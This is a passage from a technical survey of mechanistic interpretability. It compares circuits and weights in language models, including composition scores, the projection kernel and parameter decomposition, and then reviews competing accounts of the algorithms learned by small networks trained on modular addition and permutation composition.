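The last experiment is the best argument for keeping alignment maps simple, since rotations identified the right formula and flexible maps did not. But a simple map doesn't guarantee a unique or correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues used single neurons and cutoffs, which are simpler than rotations, and still found several explanations. The dormant pathway in the copying network also lies along an ordinary direction. And a rotation will miss any variable the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

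Testing on unseen inputs exposes maps that have memorised their training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer align the IOI algorithm with an untrained Pythia-410M. The trained model still had perfect IIA with a non-linear map and fairly high IIA with a rotation. However, the maps that fitted both formulas in the last experiment also passed on new inputs, so this check doesn't always expose a wrong algorithm. It doesn't help with XOR because the search had already used all four possible inputs.

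Another option is to prefer the shortest explanation. This would discard the XOR formulas that check "A or B" twice, but it wouldn't help choose between the two readings of P and Q, which use the same gates. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They suggest combining several criteria and requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. One such additional check, measuring the effect of replacing a whole component, made the direction inside GPT-2's MLP block look suspicious.

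We could also accept that a network has several valid descriptions, as it always does at different levels. Even at a single level, several descriptions may be good enough for someone who only wants to predict or control the network, because a patch through a dormant pathway still changes the output as intended. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. The comparison doesn't apply to the readings of P and Q, which are at the same level but predict different outputs after a swap, so at most one of them can be right about how the circuit responds.

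Identical structure can't by itself establish which algorithm a circuit runs, or that two circuits run the same one. Suppose two networks both have the circuit containing P and Q, with the same neurons and edges. Every overlap score would be perfect, but P could respond to swaps as NAND in one network and as NOR in the other, while Q does the opposite.

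## What does comparing weights add?

A head that appears in two circuits of the same model has the same weights in both, so comparing its whole matrices would always give a perfect match. Weights are more useful for finding which part of a matrix each task uses and how strongly two heads are connected. An edge in a circuit diagram doesn't show which directions of the residual stream the first component writes to, which of them the second reads, or how strongly.

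### Composition scores

Elhage and colleagues proposed a way to measure the strength of a connection between two heads without running the model. The product of the later head's QK matrix and the earlier head's OV matrix describes writing followed by reading, and the composition score measures how large that product is:

composition score = ‖QK · OV‖ / (‖QK‖ × ‖OV‖)

Here ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is at most 1, and it is 0 if the later head can't read anything the earlier one writes. This version applies when the earlier head wrote at the source token. If it wrote at the destination token, the formula uses the transpose of QK. To measure the effect on what the later head copies, the formula uses that head's OV matrix instead of QK.

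Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and a later head C responds only to the first, so its QK matrix has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). Two earlier heads, A and B, both have an edge to C in the model's graph.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the OV matrix | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 0) |
| What it writes when it reads (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, 0) | (0, x₁) |
| Rows of QK · OV | (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) |
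| Composition score with C | 1 | 0 |

A and B read the same information, but B writes it in a direction that C does not read. If C's QK matrix had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both heads would score 0.71, although they would still reach C through different directions. The score therefore measures how strong a connection is, but not what passes through it.

As with circuit overlap, these scores need to be compared with chance. Two matrices with random orientations score about 1/√n in a residual stream with n dimensions, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

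### Narrow channels between heads

Composition scores worked well in a two-layer model without MLP blocks, where they picked out the link between previous-token heads and induction heads. In GPT-2 small, however, *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found that pairs of heads known to work together on indirect object identification (IOI) did not score reliably higher than random pairs.

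They used singular value decomposition to split the earlier head's OV matrix into its 64 pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. Scoring the pieces separately gave a much clearer result. The squared score of the whole matrix is a weighted average of the squared scores of its pieces, so one strong connection can have little effect on the whole matrix's score when the other 63 are weak. If one piece scored 0.2 and the others 0.04, all with equal weight, the whole matrix would score only 0.047.

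One piece of the S-inhibition head (8,6) scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with the name mover (9,9). The other inhibition heads each had a similar dominant piece, and a duplicate-token head connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two of its pieces. The method did not work between a previous-token head and an induction head, where Merullo and colleagues found no such outliers, although composition scores had revealed that link in the two-layer model.

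To test whether the model uses these pieces, Merullo and colleagues removed them from the weights one at a time and measured how much more attention (9,9) gave to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. Removing the highest-scoring piece of a single inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7–14%, although the removal had little effect for one of the four heads. They also tested keeping only one piece in each inhibition head. The difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the highest-scoring pieces, and to 0.04 when they kept the pieces with the largest singular values. The piece with the largest singular value in a head is therefore not necessarily the one that matters for a given task.

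Each piece writes along a single line, so what it carries is easy to test. The researchers replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on its line. Moving the point one way shifted (9,9)'s attention away from the first name, and moving it the other way shifted attention away from the second, whichever names the prompt contained. The piece therefore carries a position, with the sign indicating which one. This may partly explain why Franco and colleagues found a negative similarity between the two name orders in the destination signals entering (9,9). The same channel could be carrying opposite values, which looks more like one algorithm with a different argument than like two algorithms.

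The channel also matters in the "laundry list" task, where the prompt lists several objects, repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to name the missing one. Merullo and colleagues set the three main inhibition pieces to values that point (9,9) to the right place in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects and reached about 51% with eight, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four. This intervention changed activations rather than weights, and the experimenters had to know the answer's position to choose the values. It is still better evidence of reuse than a list of shared heads, because it shows that the same few directions can select a name in one task and an object in the other.

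### Overlap between subspaces

A composition score depends most on the directions with large singular values. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, tried ignoring strength altogether. In GPT-2 small, a head can write only within a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its queries can read only from another subspace of the same size. The projection kernel measures how far two such subspaces overlap:

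PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to those already used. If each subspace were spanned by 64 coordinate axes and the two shared ten axes, ten cosines would be 1 and the rest 0, so PK would be 10.

Two random subspaces of this size have a PK of about 5.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If they shared one direction exactly, the expected value would rise to about 6.2, so in principle the measure can detect a narrow channel. But real weight matrices vary more than random ones, which makes such a small difference harder to interpret.

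Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, PK and the composition score largely agreed, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations were between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that drop comes from the selection, since choosing pairs high on either measure brings in many that are high on only one. But the disagreement still matters because researchers mostly look at the top-ranked pairs.

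Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested which measure better identified the heads with known roles in IOI. They ranked pairs of heads by each measure and computed the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. A quarter of the heads had a known role, so a random ranking would score around 0.25. PK averaged 0.395, while the composition score averaged 0.265, barely better than chance. PK also did better in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct. It still missed some known connections, such as those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of an inhibition head. The IOI labels also cover only one task.

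They also compared query matrices between heads, and likewise key, value and output matrices. Heads with the same role tended to have overlapping subspaces. PK ranked a pair of heads with the same role above a pair with different roles about 81% of the time. Comparing subspaces could therefore help test whether two circuits with different heads perform the same step, because heads that do so may read and write similar directions. But the tendency is too weak to establish whether any single pair shares a role. Pairs with the same role are so rare that most high-scoring pairs had different roles.

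### Many shared edges, few shared weights

Comparing edges can also lead to a different conclusion than comparing weights about how much two tasks share. Chen and colleagues looked for IOI circuits by training a mask over a model's edges. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, had combined such a mask with a second one over individual weights. Their method, DiscoGP, trains both masks together to find a small circuit that the task depends on, and sets everything else to zero.

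Two of the tasks in GPT-2 small concern reflexive pronouns. In number agreement, the model should prefer "The girls blamed themselves" to "The girls blamed herself". In gender agreement, it should prefer "Jane blamed herself" to "Jane blamed himself". The circuits for these tasks kept 2–4% of the edges and about 1.5% of the weights, and were at least 98.5% accurate. A third task, determiner-noun agreement, requires "this sketch" rather than "this sketches", and has several close variants.

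| Circuits compared | Edge Jaccard | Weight Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun number and pronoun gender | 18.3% | 0.9% |
| Pronoun number and determiner-noun | 16.2% | 1.1% |
| Pronoun gender and determiner-noun | 14.9% | 2.7% |
| Determiner-noun and three variants of it | 18.2–21.1% | 4.7–6.1% |

Random circuits of the reported sizes would have an edge similarity of about 1.3% and a weight similarity of about 0.7%. The two pronoun circuits therefore share far more edges than random circuits would, but hardly more weights. These baselines are rough, because some of the study's counts of shared weights don't fit the circuit sizes it reports.

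Yu and colleagues conjecture that edges guide the task while weights store the information the task needs. The two pronoun tasks could share edges because they use similar sentences and both require the model to find the noun that the pronoun refers to and choose a matching form. But one task depends on whether the noun is plural and the other on its gender, so the model would need different weights to recognise the relevant property.

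The idea is plausible, but there are other explanations. The pronoun circuits share only slightly more edges with each other than with the determiner-noun circuit, so much of the edge overlap may be common to all agreement tasks. There are also thousands of weights for every edge, and finer divisions tend to give lower overlap, as Li and Subramani found when they compared neurons with whole components. The search may also select arbitrarily among interchangeable weights. The higher overlap between determiner-noun variants shows that separate searches can partly agree, but a proper baseline would be the overlap between repeated searches on one task.

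A direct test would combine one pronoun circuit's edges with the other's weights. If the conjecture is right, the hybrid should do the same task as the circuit that supplied the weights. Yu and colleagues instead took the union of the two circuits, which was 98% accurate on number and 94% on gender. The union contains all the parts of both circuits, so its accuracy shows that they don't interfere much but doesn't show that they have different roles.

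### Which part of a matrix does a task use?

Pruning keeps or removes individual weights, but a mechanism may use a combination of many weights, each of which is also used by other mechanisms. Parameter decomposition instead writes the model's weights as a sum of components, so several components can contribute to the same weight.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version of this idea with three requirements. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. They give the example of a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue. The fact might involve neurons in several layers, but the network should need one component when it uses the fact, and removing that component should otherwise have no effect. In a small test network that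 computed more functions than it had neurons, the method recovered a separate component for each function, whereas a comparison of neurons would have found overlap between the functions.

The original method required too much computation to use on language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a version that requires less, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The approach works roughly as follows.

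1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces, W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …, plus a small remainder. Each piece measures how much of direction v is in its input and writes that amount of direction u.
2. Train a second network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 at every token. An importance of 0 means that the piece can be removed there without changing the output.
3. Adjust the pieces so that few are important at any one token.
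4. Check the importances by removing unimportant pieces, wholly or partly, in many combinations. Some combinations are random, and an optimizer chooses others to do as much damage as possible.

The combinations matter because two pieces may cancel each other out. Removing both would then leave the output unchanged and make them look unused, while removing only one would change the output.

Unlike the pieces from singular value decomposition, these don't have to be perpendicular, and they can outnumber the matrix's dimensions. They also depend on how the model behaves on real text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later study, describes each piece by the direction it reads, the direction it writes, and a rule for when it contributes.

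The 24 matrices in the language model yielded about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average of 205 were important per token. To compare two tasks, a researcher could list the important pieces for each and see how far the lists overlap. If a matrix is the sum of u₁v₁ᵀ and u₂v₂ᵀ, and one task needs only the first piece and the other only the second, the tasks share the matrix and possibly the edge, but no part of the computation inside the matrix. This overlap should depend less than other overlap scores on an arbitrary choice of how finely to divide the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces eightfold, the method still used between 6,500 and 7,000.

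A single piece can also span several heads. In layer 1, one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Two circuits could therefore include different heads from this layer and still depend on the same pair of pieces. Comparing only their heads would not reveal this.

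The decomposition is only approximate. Keeping just the pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a loss the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The output also changed drastically when the optimizer choosing which unimportant pieces to remove ran for 160 steps instead of 20. Some pieces seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along the direction they read or against it, so sharing a piece isn't quite proof of sharing a step.

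### What inputs decide

The weights determine what a head could do, and the input determines which of those things it does. Bushnaq and colleagues make this distinction explicit for attention. A query piece and a key piece contribute to the attention score by

(amount of v_Q at the destination) × (strength of the pair) × (amount of v_K at the source)

The middle factor, the pair's strength, comes from the weights and, in this model, the distance between the two tokens. The other two factors, the amounts of each direction, come from the text. A pair with a strength of 5 therefore contributes nothing if either direction is absent, while a pair with a strength of 1 contributes 12 if the amounts are 3 and 4. ACC++ likewise traces which directions carried attention on a particular prompt, rather than which ones could have.

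We can also find a connection in the weights without learning what it is for. Merullo and colleagues found from the weights that head (8,3) is strongly connected to the name mover (9,9), but they had to run the model on text to work out what (8,3) does. It attends to earlier words that could sensibly come next, so it attends to "pork" from "eating" but not from "drinking". When they added the head's signal to the residual stream, the effect on (9,9) was small and inconsistent.

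MLP blocks are harder to read than attention heads because a non-linear function separates their input and output matrices. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). Raising x₁ from 0 to 1 has no effect when x₂ is 0, but raises the output by 1 when x₂ is 1, so no single number from the weights can describe how x₁ affects the output. Composition scores and the projection kernel leave out MLP blocks, and parameter decomposition includes them only by testing the model on data. Researchers have read whole algorithms from the weights of some small networks trained on arithmetic, but not from the weights of a language model.

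### Different weights for the same function

Rotating the residual stream is one of several ways to change a model's weights without changing what it computes. Reordering the hidden units of an MLP block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves its output unchanged. So does rescaling when the units use the function max(0, x). For example, a unit that computes max(0, 2x) and has an outgoing weight of 3 contributes as much as one that computes max(0, x) and has an outgoing weight of 6. In an attention head, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves their product the same.

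Some of these differences are easy to remove. Comparing QK and OV products instead of the four separate matrices removes the arbitrary scaling inside a head, and rotating the residual stream doesn't affect composition scores or the projection kernel. But Yamagiwa and colleagues found that a standard way of simplifying a model's weights before analysis substantially changes composition scores. Parameter decomposition has the same limitation when comparing models, since its components must add up to one particular set of weights.

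## Do networks trained on the same arithmetic learn the same algorithm?

Different teams have reached different conclusions about which algorithm the same kind of network learns for two closely studied tasks, modular addition and the composition of permutations. These networks are small, and each is trained on a single task, so researchers can inspect every weight and run every possible input. If inspecting a network's parts could settle which algorithm it runs, it should do so here.

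### Numbers as points on a circle

Modular addition gives the remainder after dividing a + b by some number p. On a clock, for example, p is 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition with p = 59, using 80% of the 3,481 possible input pairs.

Each network learns a vector for every number. After training, these vectors often form circles, with the number t at the point

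(cos(wt), sin(wt)), where w = 2πk/p

The whole number k is the circle's frequency. If k is 1, the numbers go around the circle in order. If k is 17, each number is 17/59 of a full turn past the previous one.

Networks usually learn several circles, because on any one circle some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. One of the networks used circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. Suppose each circle gives a candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), where w depends on the circle's frequency, so the right answer scores 1. On the circle with frequency 3, an answer that is one too high scores 0.95. When the scores from all three circles are added, the right answer gets 3 and the answer that is one too high gets 0.69.

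Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy on modular addition had clearly circular vectors, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circles as a robust regularity across studies of the task. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and nobody has worked out in detail how those networks add. The two algorithms Zhong's team described apply only to the circular networks.

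### Multiplying or averaging

Zhong and colleagues compared two kinds of one-layer transformer. One had ordinary attention, learned during training, and the other had constant attention, which gives both inputs the same fixed weight. Both reached perfect accuracy on pairs they had not trained on.

The researchers concluded that the network with learned attention used the Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and others had found in a similar network. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points to get the point for their sum:

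cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then compares this point with the point for each candidate c. The resulting logit is

Clock logit = cos(w(a + b − c))

Constant attention can't multiply one input by the other, but it can add them. Zhong and colleagues concluded that this network used a different method, the Pizza algorithm, which starts from the midpoint between the two points:

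midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint can be on either side of the centre, so this step needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU units, the units that compute max(0, x). The network uses the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which doubles the midpoint's angle and ignores the side. The resulting logit is approximately

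Pizza logit = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor, the midpoint's distance from the centre, depends on the difference between the inputs, which is irrelevant to the right answer.

A clock face shows the difference, with p = 12, k = 1 and 30 degrees per hour. The inputs 2 and 6 are at 60 degrees, or (0.5, 0.87), and 180 degrees, or (−1, 0). Multiplying the coordinates as in the Clock formulas gives (−0.5, −0.87), which is the point for 8. Averaging them gives (−0.25, 0.43), which is on the line for 8 but only halfway from the centre to the circle.

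| Inputs that sum to 8 | Difference | Clock logit for 8 | Pizza logit for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, where the lines for all the sums cross. A network using the Pizza algorithm can't add them on this circle, so it needs another circle on which they aren't opposite.

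### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures.

- Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the right answer. It takes the average spread of this logit among pairs with the same difference a − b, and divides it by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b almost determines the logit, as in the Pizza algorithm.
- Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the vector for a with how it responds to small changes in the vector for b. Averaging treats the two inputs alike, so the Pizza algorithm scores 1. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is, so the responses generally differ.

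The network with constant attention had a distance irrelevance of 0.17 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.99. The one with learned attention scored 0.85 and 0.33.

The researchers also cut the networks down to a few circles. With one circle left, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate and failed at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. With three circles, the constant-attention network was 91.4% accurate and the learned-attention network was 100% accurate.

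To see what decides between the algorithms, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention:

attention used = r × learned attention + (1 − r) × constant attention

They trained networks with values of r between 0 and 1. At low values, most circular networks scored as Pizzas, and above a fairly sharp transition most scored as Clocks. The transition came at higher values of r in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. Near the transition, a network may use some circles as a Clock does and others as a Pizza does.

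However, the architecture doesn't fully determine which algorithm a network learns. After several attempts, the team trained a wide network with ordinary attention that scored 0.156 on distance irrelevance and 0.995 on gradient symmetricity, which makes it a Pizza by both measures.

### One family of networks?

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams argue that these networks are more alike than the two names suggest. The papers make different claims, and only one contradicts Zhong and colleagues.

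*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number from its remainders. For example, a sum modulo 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 must be 2, 5, 8 or 11, and one that is divisible by 4 must be 0, 4 or 8. If both conditions hold, the sum is 8. Sets like these, whose members are evenly spaced around the circle, are called cosets.

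A prime such as 59 can't be split up in this way, but a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to candidates close to the right answer on its circle and not to those on the far side. McCracken and colleagues call the set of candidates it responds to an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different sets, and only the right answer is near the middle of all of them.

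They tested this in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, they could describe the inputs to most neurons well as a wave in a plus a wave in b, both with the same frequency. Replacing the neurons with these idealised waves left accuracy at 100% under a wide range of training settings. Describing the later layers of transformers also required waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as their theory predicts. When p was 66, which is not prime, the networks more often learned frequencies that produce exact cosets.

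McCracken and colleagues describe this shared method as a template that can be implemented in different ways. They compare it to a standard graph search algorithm, which a programmer can write with different data structures. They accept that "very different pizza or clock circuits" can compute the same features, so their result is compatible with the original distinction. The networks all use several frequencies to narrow down the answer, but they could still differ in how they handle each frequency.

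Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the Clock algorithm does not occur naturally in these networks. They start from the same description of a first-layer neuron, whose input is

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ shift the two waves. If both phases equal φ, we can rewrite this as

cos φ × (cos(wa) + cos(wb)) − sin φ × (sin(wa) + sin(wb))

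The neuron then depends on a and b only through the sum of their points, which is twice the Pizza algorithm's midpoint. If this is true of every neuron with a given frequency, the group represents only the midpoint. The midpoints for all pairs of inputs fill a disc. If the two phases are unrelated, the group keeps the positions of a and b separate, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The group doesn't represent the Clock algorithm's point for a + b in either case.

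Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong's team had published. For one frequency in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the pairs (a, b) formed a disc in both networks. The Clock network's pairs should have formed a circle if attention had already computed the point for a + b.

They also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases peaks where a = b, and most neurons in both kinds of transformer peaked on or near that line. The researchers then measured the distance between the networks' distributions of peaks, where 0 means the distributions are identical. The distance was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer, and 0.17 and 0.20 between those transformers and an MLP that receives its two inputs side by side.

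#### How strong is the case against the Clock?

This is good evidence that the first layer of a network with learned attention mostly works with midpoints, but the paper also contains evidence of a remaining difference. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues applied the older measures to their own networks, neither measure always separated the two kinds of transformer. Yet the transformers' average gradient symmetricities were 0.77 apart on the same kind of distance scale, more than half of the 1.38 between the two most dissimilar architectures. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the gap as small. The gap in distance irrelevance was much smaller, at 0.21.

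The gradients likely differ because, in the networks with learned attention, a few first-layer neurons also respond to a wave in a + b, which requires multiplying the inputs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret this as attention acting as a weak non-linearity. The network that Zhong and colleagues called a Clock is therefore probably closer to a Pizza with some multiplication added than to a pure Clock.

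The claim that Clocks don't occur may also depend on the architecture. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined a model that receives images of two numbers and generates an image of their sum. The paper found products of the two inputs' coordinates before the non-linear step of a feed-forward block, where the Clock algorithm needs them. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still gives the original account, in which the standard network runs the Clock algorithm.

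Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extend their claim to the MLP that forms a torus, arguing that all four architectures turn a torus of input pairs into a circle of answers. That description is too coarse to be very informative. The torus is the set of all input pairs and the circle is the set of all possible sums, so nearly any network that places numbers on circles and adds them correctly will fit the description. The shared disc is a more substantial finding because it concerns an intermediate step, but the MLP that forms a torus doesn't have the disc.

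### Two readings of the same permutation networks

Modular addition forms a group. A group is a set of operations in which doing one operation after another always gives an operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards also form a group. In the composition task, a network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must name the single rearrangement equivalent to doing x and then y.

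#### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and concluded that the networks use representation theory, the branch of mathematics that describes groups with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices for two rearrangements gives the matrix for doing both. Their proposed algorithm has three steps.

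1. Look up the matrices for x and y.
2. Multiply them in the hidden layer.
3. For each candidate z, multiply the result by the matrix that undoes z, and add up the diagonal entries. This total, called the trace, is the candidate's score.

If z is the right answer, undoing it puts every card back and the trace is as large as possible. With ordinary 5 × 5 matrices for rearranging cards, the trace counts the cards that z puts in the right place. The right answer scores 5 and a wrong one scores at most 3, because misplacing one card always misplaces another. The networks mostly used a 4 × 4 version, which lowers every score by one. They also used a simpler representation that records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The Clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations.

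In the main network Chughtai and colleagues studied, these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits. Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They found the same signs of the algorithm in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, but the representations varied with the random starting weights. They call this weak universality, meaning networks share a general algorithm but not the specific circuits.

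#### Ruling out cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same setup and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the even-or-odd case. They found that most neurons take only a few distinct values across all inputs, and that a neuron takes the same value for every rearrangement in the same coset. For example, one coset contains every rearrangement that moves the first card to the fifth place.

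To see how a neuron can use this, suppose we want to know whether doing x and then y moves the first card to the fifth place. We only need to know i, the place where x puts the first card, and j, the place from which y moves a card to the fifth place. The answer is yes exactly when i = j.

A typical neuron gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and subtracts the value for j from the value for i. If i and j are both 2, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If i is 2 and j is 4, the result is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the neuron fires and rules out the whole coset. If i is 4 and j is 2, the result is −4, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. The answers to all 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the rearrangement.

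Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on rearrangements of five objects. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that didn't fit the coset pattern left accuracy unchanged. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution to the hidden layer reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%. They expected both results if the neurons' output depends mainly on whether the two contributions cancel out. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which removes the need for a second neuron, reduced the loss.

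The two algorithms are hard to distinguish by their outputs. The number of cards that z puts in the right place equals both the trace of a 5 × 5 matrix and the number of these cosets that z shares with the right answer. Stander and colleagues use a general version of this argument to explain why the logits look as though the network had multiplied matrices.

### How the two readings fit together

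Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described the individual neurons. The 4 × 4 representation comes with five evenly spaced vectors, b₁ to b₅, one for each place in the row of cards. Every matrix in the representation simply shuffles these vectors. The network also learns a direction, a, and each place's value is the dot product of a with that place's vector:

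value of place i = a · bᵢ

Each neuron's response to an input is a weighted sum of the entries in that input's matrix, as in the representation reading. But since the matrix only shuffles five vectors, the response can take only five values (for example, 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4), one for each coset.

Neither reading had explained how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has neurons for all 25 pairs of vectors and that these neurons all use the same direction a. As a result, the circuit treats all inputs alike, and a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

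This also explained why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size, which had puzzled them. For the common representation, the smallest set of vectors that the matrices shuffle has five members, so the complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons. For the rarer one, the set has ten members and the circuit needs at least 100 neurons.

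### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues tested the three explanations with compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). The method assumes that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its accuracy without running every input.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
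2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a minimum for the idealised network's margin, the amount by which the right answer beats every wrong one.
3. Calculate the most by which the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce this margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must get all of these right, so their share of all pairs is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

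If the margin is 10 and the differences can reduce it by at most 3, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the network may still be right, but that pair doesn't count toward the guarantee. A wrong explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but can't make it false. The calculation also has to be faster than running the network on every input, or the explanation would add nothing.

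Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects and calculated the guarantees.

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| The coset explanation | 0% | not reported |
| The combined explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| The combined explanation, the 55 networks with no known departure from it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

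The average of 50.4% combines very different results: the combined explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. Many of the networks where it failed did work differently. In some, the direction a varied between neurons, and in others, some of the 25 pairs were missing. The representation explanation gave no useful guarantee either, and it doesn't specify how the ReLU units would multiply the matrices.

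A good guarantee strongly supports an explanation, but a poor one is only weak evidence against it. The coset-based idealised networks favoured the right answers, but by less than the allowance for differences from the real networks. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this allowance may be too pessimistic. Even a good guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is unique, because several explanations can fit the same small network.

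Even so, the proofs revealed gaps that earlier tests had missed. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions of individual neurons, including the networks where the combined explanation failed. Two networks can therefore match neuron by neuron, in both their representations and their cosets, and still combine those neurons differently. Interventions hadn't exposed the problem either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset algorithm as described, and the effects were in the same direction as Stander's.

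The two original teams had access to every weight and every possible input but still disagreed about the algorithm. Researchers made progress by requiring an explanation precise enough to calculate with. The same approach could help with modular addition, where researchers could turn the Clock and midpoint accounts of a network with learned attention into proofs and compare how much of the network's accuracy each proof guarantees.

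Doing this for a language model would be much harder. The original work on compact proofs used one-layer transformers without MLP blocks, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. Even in these models, small unexplained errors accumulated from step to step and weakened the guarantees.

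## How can circuits in two different models be compared?

To compare circuits between two models, researchers first have to decide what makes a part of one model correspond to a part of the other. Head 3 of layer 5 in one language model, for example, has no fixed counterpart in another, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary.

### Five kinds of correspondence

Trott proposes five possibilities, by analogy with neuroscience, where researchers compare brains without matching them cell by cell.

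| Kind | What has to match | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the parts do | Both models have heads that copy a name to the output |
| Positional | Where the parts are | The heads are about halfway through the layers in both models |
| Developmental | When the parts appear in training | The heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Relational | How the parts connect to others | The heads read from previous-token heads |
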